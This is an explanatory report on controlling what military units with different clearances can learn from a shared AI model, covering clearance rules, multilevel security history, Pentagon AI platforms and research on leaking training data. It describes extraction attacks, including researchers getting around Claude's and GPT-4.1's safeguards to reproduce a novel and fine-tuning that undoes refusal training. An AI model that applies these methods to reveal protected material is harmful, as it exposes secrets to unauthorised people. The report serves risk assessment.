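# Access controls for AI models shared by military units with different clearances

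## How do clearances and need-to-know work, and what does a shared AI model change?

Access control for a shared AI model means deciding what each user may learn from it. The problem is especially serious for armed forces, which want many units to use the same model even though those units are not allowed to see one another's secrets. For example, a supply office and two groups of intelligence analysts might all have permission to question one system. The danger is cross-group leakage, in which the system gives one group protected information that only another group may see. Break-ins by outsiders are a separate problem, as is the risk that the company that built the model might see the military's questions.

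The rules that such a system has to respect date from the time of paper and safes.

### Levels, need-to-know and compartments

The United States sorts classified information into three levels by the harm its disclosure could do. Under *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), information is Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. Everything below Confidential is unclassified.

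A person's clearance is the highest level of information they are approved to see. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) describes a clearance as a sign that investigators have completed certain checks and that the government trusts the person with information up to that level. Higher clearances require more extensive background investigations.

A clearance alone does not entitle anyone to read a particular document. Under the 2009 order, a reader must also have a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know, in addition to a favourable decision on eligibility. Need-to-know means that someone in the executive branch has determined that this person requires this specific information for an authorised government task. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, a history of secure computing written in 2005, gives the example of an engineer with a Secret clearance who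 works on one cryptographic device. She may read the Secret papers about that device, but not those about spy satellites or cryptographic devices that other teams are building. Access is restricted this way because a secret is easier to contain when fewer people know it, and few people need most of the information at their clearance level.

The holder of a document usually judges whether a colleague needs to see it. For some subjects, the government controls need-to-know more strictly by creating a compartment, a named category that requires separate approval on top of a clearance. Landwehr gives the example of a compartment called NUCLEAR for everything about nuclear weapons. A document can belong to several compartments, and its reader then needs approval for each one. The 2009 order describes a similar control, the special access program, which only a few senior officials may create, and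 only for a reasonably small number of people. Some documents also carry a caveat, such as "Originator Controlled", which means the office that wrote the document must agree before anyone passes it on.

The military uses two kinds of access control. The law forbids giving information to people without the right clearance and compartments, and Landwehr calls these restrictions mandatory. Deciding whether a cleared colleague needs a document is discretionary. A computer can apply the mandatory rules by comparing markings, but the discretionary decisions depend on what a person is currently working on, which the document's markings don't record.

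### Labels and dominance

The mandatory rules have an exact mathematical form. A label is a pair (*L*, *C*), where *L* is a level and *C* is a set of compartments, possibly empty. Documents have labels and so do users. One label dominates another when its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments:

(*L*₁, *C*₁) dominates (*L*₂, *C*₂) if and only if *L*₁ ≥ *L*₂ and *C*₁ ⊇ *C*₂.

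A user may read a document only if the user's label dominates the document's. Even then, access still depends on a discretionary judgement about the user's need-to-know.

In a hypothetical example, a supply unit has clearance to Secret and no compartments, so its label is (Secret, ∅). Desk A, a group of analysts, has the label (Top Secret, {A}). Desk B, which works on a different operation, has (Top Secret, {B}). Both desks' labels dominate the supply unit's. Neither desk's label dominates the other's, because their levels are equal and neither {A} nor {B} includes the other. Desk B's analysts hold the highest clearance level, but they are not allowed to read even a Confidential paper in compartment A.

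| Label of the document | Supply unit | Desk A | Desk B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, no compartment | may read | may read | may read |
| Top Secret, no compartment | no | may read | may read |
| Secret, compartment A | no | may read | no |
| Confidential, compartment B | no | no | may read |
| Top Secret, compartments A and B | no | no | no |

Three levels and two compartments give 12 labels, because each level can be combined with neither compartment, A, B, or both. The supply unit dominates two of these labels. Each desk dominates six, three of which are common to both desks. No unit dominates the remaining three, which contain both compartments. Each new compartment doubles the number of labels, so an organisation with 20 compartments would have more than three million possible labels.

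Mathematicians call this arrangement a partial order because some pairs of labels have no ranking. It is also a lattice, which means that any two labels have a lowest label that dominates both. For the two desks, that label is (Top Secret, {A, B}). Logrippo (2025), in *Security theory for data flow and access control*, objects to the usual assumption that a secure system needs a lattice. For any two groups, a lattice must contain a label for someone who can receive both groups' data, but an organisation may have a policy that no such person should exist. Logrippo shows that the partial order alone is enough to enforce the rules. In the case of the two desks, material drawn from both compartments has a well-defined label but may have no permitted reader. The same problem arises when an AI system writes an answer from several sources.

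### No reading up, no writing down

In the early 1970s the US Air Force sponsored research into computers that could safely hold information at several levels. Bell and LaPadula, working at the research corporation MITRE, began a mathematical model of such a computer in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). They counted any access without the proper clearance or need-to-know as a compromise, and they required proof that a compromise was impossible, not just unlikely. Their finished model has several axioms, which Landwehr condenses into two rules.

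The first rule is "no read up". A program working for a user may read a document only if the program's label dominates the document's. This applies the rule for paper documents to computers.

The second rule is "no write down". A program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's. The rule guards against the analysts' software, since the analysts at Desk A have passed a background investigation and know not to copy their reports into a Secret folder. Suppose a clerk in the supply unit hides a small program inside a Secret spreadsheet and asks an analyst at Desk A to look at it. When the analyst opens the spreadsheet, the program runs with the analyst's permissions, so it can read files in compartment A and copy them into a folder that the clerk can open. Programs that appear useful but secretly do something else are called Trojan horses, and ordinary file permissions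 do not stop them.

With both rules in force, the trick fails at either level. If the analyst opens the spreadsheet at (Top Secret, {A}), the hidden program can read the reports but cannot write to the clerk's Secret folder. At (Secret, ∅), it can write to the folder but cannot read the reports. Neither users nor administrators can switch the rules off, because if they could, a Trojan horse could too.

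An analyst can still send the supply unit a message by logging in at Secret and typing it. The rules don't prevent the analyst from typing a secret from memory. They are based on trusting people whom the government has investigated, but not trusting any program those people run.

That division is stricter than military practice, where people constantly pass information down to lower levels after removing the sensitive parts. Bell and LaPadula therefore included "trusted subjects", programs allowed to break the second rule because there is good reason to believe they will not leak information. Landwehr noted that their model gives little guidance on which programs deserve this trust.

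### Running computers that hold secrets

The simplest way to keep classification levels apart is to give each level its own machine. Everyone who uses a machine may then see everything on it, and security depends mostly on controlling who can enter the room. Early computers were too expensive for this, so some sites had groups take turns on the same machine. Security officers then had to worry about data left in memory or on the disk after a Top Secret session.

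A second arrangement, "system high", requires every user to have clearance for everything the machine holds. The computer then only has to enforce need-to-know, with ordinary file permissions. For the three units, this would mean investigating every supply clerk for a Top Secret clearance and approving everyone for both compartments, which defeats the purpose of compartments.

The ambitious option is multilevel security (MLS), in which one machine holds information with different labels, serves users with different labels, and shows each user only what their label permits. An early attempt, the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system of the late 1960s, ran at several places in the Pentagon. It recorded every file a user opened during a session and gave each new file the highest level and all the compartments of the files opened so far. Because labels could rise but never fall during a session, the system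 tended to classify too much. It also could not stop a Trojan horse from copying secrets into an existing unclassified file, and the Department of Defense never certified it for multilevel use.

The effort seemed worthwhile because a 1974 estimate, cited by Cryptosmith, put the possible saving at $100 million a year for the Air Force alone. In 1985 the Department of Defense published criteria for evaluating secure systems, known as the Orange Book. Its top grade required a mathematical proof that the design enforced the security policy. Honeywell built a system that earned the grade, and very few other companies tried. In one project, reaching high assurance added 26% to labour hours. Nearly all the multilevel products that appeared met only the lowest grade that counted as multilevel, and as of 2005 no vendor had a true off-the-shelf product.

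The trouble was partly expense and partly covert channels, which are ways of passing information that nobody designed for the purpose. A Top Secret program can encode a number in the amount of memory it occupies, and a Secret program can read that number by checking how much memory is free. Varying delays at a shared disk can also carry a message. Engineers looked for such channels by trying to prove non-interference, the property that data a user is not allowed to see has no effect on what that user receives. They could prove this about a design, but nobody could show conclusively that the finished machine matched the design, and developers found it almost impossible to remove every channel. The evaluators came to accept systems with known channels if the developers measured them and limited the damage.

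The strict rules also got in the way of the work. Commanders wanted to send targets picked from highly classified satellite images to combat units whose radios handled only Secret or below, which "no write down" forbids. Developers installed privileged programs to get around the rule, which made customers wonder why they had paid so much to have it verified. Meanwhile, computers became so cheap that putting two on a desk cost less than one multilevel machine, and most of the military settled on a separate network for each level. Intelligence agencies could not fully do the same because they had too many combinations of compartments to build a network for each.

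Interest in multilevel security has revived with AI. GovConWire's *Why Multi-Level Security Is Critical in the Air Force’s Push* reports that the Air Force made it a priority in its April 2026 AI strategy. A spokesperson said the benefit is being able to build models in less classified settings and move them securely to more highly classified networks. Bell and LaPadula's rules already permit this upward movement. A model trained on Top Secret documents that then serves a unit with a Secret clearance is a much harder case.

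### What a shared model changes

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time by calculating what is likely to come next. It does this using its weights, the numbers it learns in training, of which there are often many billions. During training, a program compares the model's prediction of how a piece of text continues with the real continuation, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the real continuation more likely. Repeating this over an enormous body of text teaches the model to use language, but it can also leave facts and whole passages from the training data in the weights.

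Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of data. An intelligence agency might fine-tune a general model on several years of its own reports so that the model learns the agency's vocabulary and subject matter.

The context is the text the model is given to produce an answer: its instructions, the user's question, and any supplied documents. It affects the answer but does not change the model's weights.

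In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program automatically finds the passages in a document collection that seem most relevant to a user's question and places them in the context with the question. The model never trains on the collection. Ron Wilcom of Clarity Business Solutions, cited by GovConWire, says most government uses of AI combine a general-purpose model with the agency's own data in this way.

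When an analyst at Desk B asks for a file, the computer compares the analyst's label with the file's label and either opens the file or refuses. Security engineers call the component that does this a reference monitor. Every access must go through it, nobody should be able to tamper with it, and it should be small enough for outside experts to verify. The check works because the file is separate and has one label, and because refusing to open it keeps all of its contents from the analyst.

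Suppose instead that the armed forces fine-tune one model on documents from all three units. This is more than a theoretical possibility, because the Pentagon plans to train models on classified data. Supply tables, reports in compartment A and reports in compartment B would all adjust the same weights, so no weight would belong to a particular document. A reference monitor can decide whether a supply clerk may use the model, but once the clerk has permission, the model calculates every answer from weights that all the documents have shaped. If the clerk asks why fuel deliveries to a certain port have doubled, the true explanation may be an operation in compartment A. The clerk has not opened a forbidden file, so the computer has had no opportunity to compare the two labels and refuse access.

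One could still apply the old rules by giving the weights a label. Weights trained on material from all three units would be labeled (Top Secret, {A, B}), the same label ADEPT-50 would give a new file created after a session had opened all of that material. None of the three units' clearances dominates that label, so under a strict reading none of them could use the model meant to serve all three. Training a separate model for each unit avoids this, but it requires repeated training and brings back the separate machines of the past.

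The remaining choice is to treat the model as a trusted subject, a program that may read everything and answer everyone because someone has established that it will not leak. Engineers hoped to establish this for security kernels by keeping them small and inspecting them closely, but found them hard to keep small. A language model is enormous, nobody wrote its weights by hand, and nobody can yet prove that a given secret will never affect its answers. This property, called non-interference, looks especially hard to achieve with shared weights, since every training document changes them a little.

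Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, trace the difficulty to an assumption in the label systems of the 1970s and 1980s that data is labeled before anyone uses it and keeps its label afterward. A copied file can keep its label, but a summary that a model writes from a confidential document is new text and has no label unless another part of the system attaches one. They want restrictions to follow the data through the model and into its output.

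A shared model also makes need-to-know harder to enforce, even among people with identical labels. Landwehr warned in 1981 that computers let users browse through everything at or below their clearance, which would be conspicuous in a room full of safes. He also warned that a single database query could combine facts from many files in ways no one could manage on paper. Some combinations are more sensitive than their parts. His example is a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon", each harmless alone but together possibly Top Secret. A model that uses thousands of documents to answer plain questions makes both browsing and combining easier, and the user doesn't need to know which documents to ask for.

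A shared model can expose protected information to the wrong unit in four ways. Its weights may retain the information after training. Its context may contain the information, from an instruction, an earlier exchange or another user's document. In a RAG system, the document search may retrieve a passage that the user is not allowed to see. Finally, the servers may process several units' requests on the same hardware, where traces of one request can affect another.

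## Which AI models do military units share today, and are they trained on classified data?

The US armed forces share AI models in two settings. On GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, well over a million people use commercial chatbots for office work. On classified networks, a smaller group uses similar models to analyse intelligence and plan operations. According to press reports from March 2026, the models on classified networks could take secret documents as input but were not trained on them. The Pentagon was then discussing whether to train models on such documents, and no information made public since then shows that the training has begun.

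### Unclassified work on GenAI.mil

The Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 for its roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The first model available was Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department added Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over limits on military use prevented this.

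The platform grew quickly. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference in September 2026 that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the administration took office. He said 1.7 million had now used GenAI.mil, and about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that higher count from a top official. The two figures can't both be current, because the users in one week can't outnumber all users to date. Mazol's figure may have been out of date, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same total at the start of July, before ChatGPT and Grok arrived.

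All three models are approved at Impact Level 5, a level on the department's security scale for cloud systems that covers controlled unclassified information. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) describes this as sensitive government information that is not classified but requires specific safeguards. People use ChatGPT Mil for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. They can upload files, group their work into projects and build custom assistants for repetitive jobs such as filling out travel forms. Leaks between units could still do harm, for instance by exposing someone's personnel file. But the department can offer one platform to three million people largely because classified information is not supposed to be on it.

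### Frontier models on classified networks

The best-documented classified use of AI models is in the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, mark possible targets. A user can then compare the available weapons, order a strike and watch its effects in the same system.

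Adding large language models lets users ask questions in plain English. The models can also look for patterns across thousands of marked objects and suggest courses of action. One Maven tool analyses documents that users upload, and another lets users build assistants supplied with their organisation's information. Both tools put military material into the model's context. When Claude did this work, it ran on top of existing software and was present only in tightly controlled parts of the classified environment, according to an expert in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. It was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

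Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had more than 100,000 by September 2026. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands the following month. Growth on this scale makes need-to-know harder to manage, because a supply command and a targeting cell may use the same platform for very different work.

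NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs its military operations, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. Even a foreign officer with a high clearance may not see American material unless the United States has approved it for release. Maven has a portal for handling these approvals and sending approved material to partner networks. It includes a library of disclosure policies that staff can consult through a language model, which CSIS expects could speed up a notoriously slow process.

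For more than a year, Claude was the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) used in this classified work. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring it to classified networks, and it was still the only model there in February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic then refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use, because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered Pentagon staff to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge overturned the designation in August, but a second case was still before an appeals court in September.

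The Pentagon kept moving to other suppliers while the lawsuits went on. On 10 September 2026 Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. Maven had switched months earlier, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven's users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said they much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, though he was defending his own department's decision.

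Changing suppliers was hard even though the models had not been trained on classified data. Michael said fitting a model into classified systems takes far more work than running it on a public cloud. If Claude had been trained on secret reports, its replacements would have needed the same training to match it. The Pentagon would also have had to store or destroy Claude's classified weights.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to bring more AI models to classified networks. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, some of which, such as Microsoft and Amazon, joined to provide infrastructure. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for Secret data, and Impact Level 7, for Top Secret and other highly sensitive data, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. It was unclear at the time which companies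 already had permission to operate on these networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some had contracts and others were still settling the details.

Mazol said in September that the department would spread frontier models across its Secret and Top Secret networks and into special access programs. If two of these programs shared a model, they would be like Desks A and B, neither of which may see the other's material. As long as the model only reads documents, each program can keep its secrets out of the other's answers by keeping its documents out of the other's context. That would no longer work if the model were trained on both programs' documents.

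### The March 2026 plan to train on classified data

MIT Technology Review, citing a US defense official, reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing plans for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, this was the first known sign that makers of large language models might do so. Earlier contracts had covered only older computer-vision models and commercially available data.

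The Pentagon would first test how well models performed after training on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. If the Pentagon then went ahead, an AI company would place a copy of its model in a data centre accredited for classified projects and train it there on classified data. This training could build surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the model's weights. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. OpenAI and xAI were the likely participants because both had recently signed agreements with the department, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

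One argument for training models on classified data is that some skills are hard to convey in a model's context. A general model can describe a satellite photograph, but an experienced analyst has seen thousands and knows which details matter. A page of instructions can pass on only a little of that knowledge. Training the model on many images, each paired with an analyst's notes, might teach it to interpret images as the analyst does. Engadget notes that training could also help the model answer more accurately about situations that resemble past events the public never learned of.

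Brandon Stackpole, who manages a US Army program for classified communications, makes a broader case in AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*. He describes three stages of training:

1. Unclassified military documents teach the model the vocabulary and how to structure a briefing.
2. On a network with no connection to the internet, the model trains on a large library of classified material, such as reports on the real capabilities of a rival's navy.
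3. Cleared analysts correct and rank its answers, and further training adjusts the model to match their judgements.

Stackpole writes that such work is already happening on isolated government networks, but he names no system, so his article is weak evidence that any unit uses one.

Training does not separate skills from facts. When a model is trained to predict what analysts wrote about thousands of secret images, it learns from both their way of reasoning and the place names, dates and weapons in their reports. This is a problem because the Pentagon might want every unit to have the skill, but only a few people are allowed to know the facts.

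Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that leaks to the public internet or back to the AI company are comparatively easy to prevent. He was more worried about leaks between military groups that share a model. If the whole department used one model trained on classified data, the model could reveal classified information to staff without the right clearance, and this risk would be hard to remove completely.

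Mehta's distinction follows from who needs access. Outsiders have no reason to use the military's version, so the Pentagon can keep it on an isolated network and refuse them accounts. But analysts from both desks have to use a shared model, so blocking access won't work.

Stackpole's assurances mostly concern outsiders. He argues that the isolated network "ensures nothing leaks", but isolation does not keep Desk A's secrets from Desk B if both desks are on the network. He also says that RAG stops the model from answering from memory, because it must first find documents that contain the answer and then cite them. Citations help an analyst check an answer, but the model still writes about those documents using the same weights, which retain what it has learned.

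The trial on unclassified images could show how much training improves a model's accuracy, and so whether the benefit is worth any risk, but it would not show whether a model leaks secrets. The Pentagon would need a separate test for that. For example, it could train a model on invented secrets and then have users without permission try to extract them.

Contracts released since March contain only hints about whether the plan has gone ahead. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes agreements that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. They call for "iterative refinement" of frontier models for uses that include intelligence analysis. The companies could also receive test datasets and briefings on military missions to guide development, but none of these terms amounts to permission to train on secret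 reports.

A later OpenAI contract is more suggestive of training on classified data. On 27 February 2026 the company agreed to let the military use its services on classified networks, and the contract has a section on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". The government blacked out the section's text before releasing it, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Another document defines Mission Models as models for national security work that rarely refuse requests, although OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft and that the final contract left out the wording on refusals. Refining the models could mean training them on classified data or adjusting their behaviour with unclassified data. The contract also predates the March report, which described training on classified data as still under discussion.

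### Building models low and moving them up

The Air Force's April 2026 strategy offers a safer way to share a model, which is to build it at a lower classification and then move it to higher ones. GovConWire reports that the strategy calls for automated security checks on everything from central cloud servers to computers near the fighting. The Air Force has also ordered a $120 million security system from General Dynamics Information Technology, intended to protect data at all classification levels on 187 bases.

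This direction is safer under the label rules because the weights of a model trained only on unclassified documents can carry the lowest label, which every unit's label dominates. The Air Force can then put copies on its Secret and Top Secret networks without exposing any unit's secrets through the weights. Desk A can give its copy a compartment A report to read without changing the weights, but it still has to keep the report out of the context of anyone else's question.

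The drawback is that the model learns nothing from classified data. If Desk A wants the model to read images as the desk's own analysts do, it can fine-tune its copy on compartment A reports, but that copy's label then rises to (Top Secret, {A}). Desk B and the supply unit can't use that copy, and the Air Force can't move the improved weights back down to the network where it built the original. Over time, the units would end up with separate models again.

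## How can a model trained on classified documents reveal them to the wrong unit?

A model trained on classified documents can reveal them in four ways. It can repeat their wording, restate their facts in new words, reveal that a particular document was in the training data, or reach a conclusion that follows from several documents but appears in none of them. Researchers have produced each of these leaks with public text, invented facts or private records. Nobody has published a test of a model trained on classified documents, so estimates of the military's risk rest on those experiments.

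### How a document gets into the weights

Suppose one of Desk A's reports contains the sentence "The convoy leaves Port Linden on 14 May." During training, a program splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives the model all the tokens up to "on". The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The program then calculates a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "14". If that probability is 1%, the loss is about 4.6. The program works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it.

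After this step, the model gives "14" a slightly higher probability in that position. The probability tends to rise again each time the model trains on the sentence. Once it reaches 90%, the loss is only about 0.1 and the model will usually write the right date. Training on other text changes the same weights and can undo some of the effect. Learning a skill and learning a fact both reduce the loss, so training does not separate the two.

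### Verbatim recall

Extraction means prompting a model to reproduce particular training text word for word, or nearly so. In the usual test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the other 50. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a tester must also try comparable text from outside the training data. If the model reproduces both equally well, it may be copying from the prompt rather than recalling its training data.

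Commercial models can reproduce nearly all of a book. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from August and September 2025 that recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok produced the text on a plain request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got around their safeguards. The novel was an extreme case, as most of the experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered no more than a tenth of the book.

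Training a model to refuse such requests leaves the text in its weights. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's matches with a test book covered about 7% of it on average, and none ran longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single passages of more than 460 words, although much of the coverage came from matches of five to nine words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone made the models reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that the new training text has to overlap with the model's original training data. Desk B's reports would meet that condition if they were part of the shared training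 data, and Desk B could then unintentionally make Desk A's text easier to extract by fine-tuning its copy of the model on those reports again.

A secret report may appear in training data only once, though, while a famous novel appears many times. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured the effect of repetition in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, repeating each between 1 and 50 times, and then gave the models the words that had preceded each one. The models reproduced almost none of those planted once. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16% of those planted five times, 64% of those planted ten times and 95% of those planted twenty times. Gemma 3 1B stayed near zero up to ten repetitions but reached 62% at fifty.

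In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 real discharge summaries from a German hospital and tried to recover the names in them. How often a name appeared in the summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the models revealed it. The researchers suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more. In the strictest test, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights completed only eight names correctly. The same model had guessed 13 correctly before fine-tuning, so a test for leaks needs to compare the results from before and after.

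These are all deliberate attempts, but models can also reproduce training text in ordinary use. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the output of three open models with everything the models had trained on. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were long passages copied whole from a training document. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, 14 to 52 in 10,000 were. With no prompt, or only a common word, the models often reproduced as much training text as they did from document openings, but most of it was duplicated licences, code and templates. The military equivalent might be a distribution list printed on every report in a compartment, which could itself be sensitive.

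### Paraphrase

A model can disclose a fact without repeating any sentence it has seen. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in the passages planted in one model's training data. Some of these passages were biographies. One model saw each biography in several wordings, and it could still supply the personal details when a question used yet another wording. When the questioner knew only the person's name, a model with 8 billion weights trained on varied wordings did better than one trained on many exact copies.

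This finding matters more for intelligence work than the recall of novels does, because an operation such as a convoy may appear in a situation report, a fuel request and a commander's briefing, each written by a different person. A program that removes duplicates would keep all three, so the model would be trained on the same fact three times. A test that looks for exact matches would also miss an answer that gives the convoy's date in different words.

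### Membership inference

In membership inference, someone who has a piece of text tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. The simplest method measures the model's loss on the text, since a model usually predicts text better if it was trained on it. If the attack succeeds, an analyst in one unit could learn that a leaked draft is genuine, or that another unit has a file on a certain person.

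Researchers score these attacks by the chance that they rank a random training document above a random document from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to run one of the strongest known attacks (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). The attack scored below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74. In Wei and colleagues' largest model, the best attack scored 0.57 on biographies planted once, 0.90 on those planted 16 times and 1.0 on those planted 64 times.

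Fine-tuning exposes documents more because it usually passes over a small dataset several times. Scores were above 0.96 for some of Noor and colleagues' fine-tuned models. Still, the attacker must already have the text or a good guess at it, and many attacks need the exact probabilities the model calculates, which a chat service can hide.

Membership scores are also poor predictors of the other leaks. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between successful membership inference and extraction. In Noor and colleagues' experiments, the membership attack predicted which planted secrets the model would reveal hardly better than chance. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) found that attacks based on sampling a model's answers did not significantly beat a method that never used the model, and recommends testing extraction document by document. An evaluator who ran only a membership test could therefore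 approve a model that outputs a telephone number from its training documents.

### Conclusions that no document states

A model may be able to infer a secret even if every document that states it is removed from the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". They used no known city within 2,000 kilometres of that place and added errors to the distances. The model could then say that City 50337 was Paris, that it was in France and what people eat there, although no training document identified it as Paris. The researchers call the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex patterns, but GPT-4 was better at it than GPT-3.5.

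Flight times and fuel deliveries in unclassified or Secret tables might together reveal the location of a base that only people cleared for compartment A may know about. The model would have combined this information during training.

Models find it harder to combine separate facts when they must answer without writing out their reasoning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models learned pairs of invented facts perfectly but did no better than chance on questions that required both, unless they wrote out their reasoning first. Newer models have partly overcome this for facts they already know well. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without written reasoning. The limit would protect few secrets, because a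 user can ask the model to reason step by step.

### What carries over to classified documents

Models seldom reproduced a detail that appeared only once, which is the most reassuring result for the military. But the Pentagon's plan makes memorisation more likely, partly because the model would learn from the classified material last, after public text. Wei and colleagues found that the finished model had forgotten passages planted only in the first quarter of training, but remembered more when the passages were planted only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) likewise found that text seen very late in training can leave a stronger trace than earlier text repeated far more often.

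Model size also matters, since Wei and colleagues found that their larger model needed fewer repetitions to memorise a passage. The controlled experiments mostly used models with between 1 and 8 billion weights, and frontier models are larger. Desk B's analysts would also be well placed to prompt a frontier model for memorised passages, because they know the format, vocabulary and unit names of reports much like Desk A's.

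Testing with invented secrets would help, but the results are hard to apply to real data. *Unmasking the Secret Code* reports that planting additional test secrets can sharply increase the memorisation of those already there. The evidence shows that a shared model could leak, but not how much of a particular set of classified reports it would reveal. Even a low rate may be too high for secrets, because users who could extract 1% of 10,000 protected facts would have 100 of them.

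### Why the usual defences only lower the odds

In *Position*, a Microsoft paper, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue that no organisation should rely on defences that work only some of the time. They consider what a company can do before, during and after fine-tuning.

Before training, Desk A can delete duplicates and remove names, addresses and account numbers. This reduces memorisation, but the model may still memorise some of what remains. Removing sensitive details also works better for personal data than for plans or policies, because a report on an operation might have little left to learn from once every sensitive fact was gone.

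After training, a filter can inspect each answer for code names, classification markings or other suspicious patterns, but it cannot determine which training document an answer came from. Suppose the supply clerk asks about the extra fuel, and the model answers that naval activity near the port has increased. The answer would be the same whether the model learned this from a newspaper or from a compartment A report. If the model produced 10,000 leaking answers in a year, even a filter that stopped 99.9% of them would let ten reach the wrong people.

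Regularisation is a group of training techniques that discourage a model from fitting individual examples too closely. Bhatt and colleagues argue that the secret may be spread over a whole department's files, in which case regularisation strong enough to hide it would also stop authorised users from benefiting from it.

They argue about what these defences can guarantee, and do not measure how often a fine-tuned model leaks when an organisation uses several together. Microsoft also sells a product built on their alternative, which lets a user access a fine-tuned model only if that user may read every document it was fine-tuned on. The military has accepted imperfect protection before, as when evaluators approved computers with known covert channels, but engineers had measured how much information could escape from those computers, whereas scrubbing and filtering have no such measured limit.

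### Differential privacy and the problem of groups

Differential privacy does come with a limit. It is a property of the training procedure, and it restricts how much any one document can change the result. Let *M* be the procedure, and let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ in a single document. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set *S* of possible resulting models,

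Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

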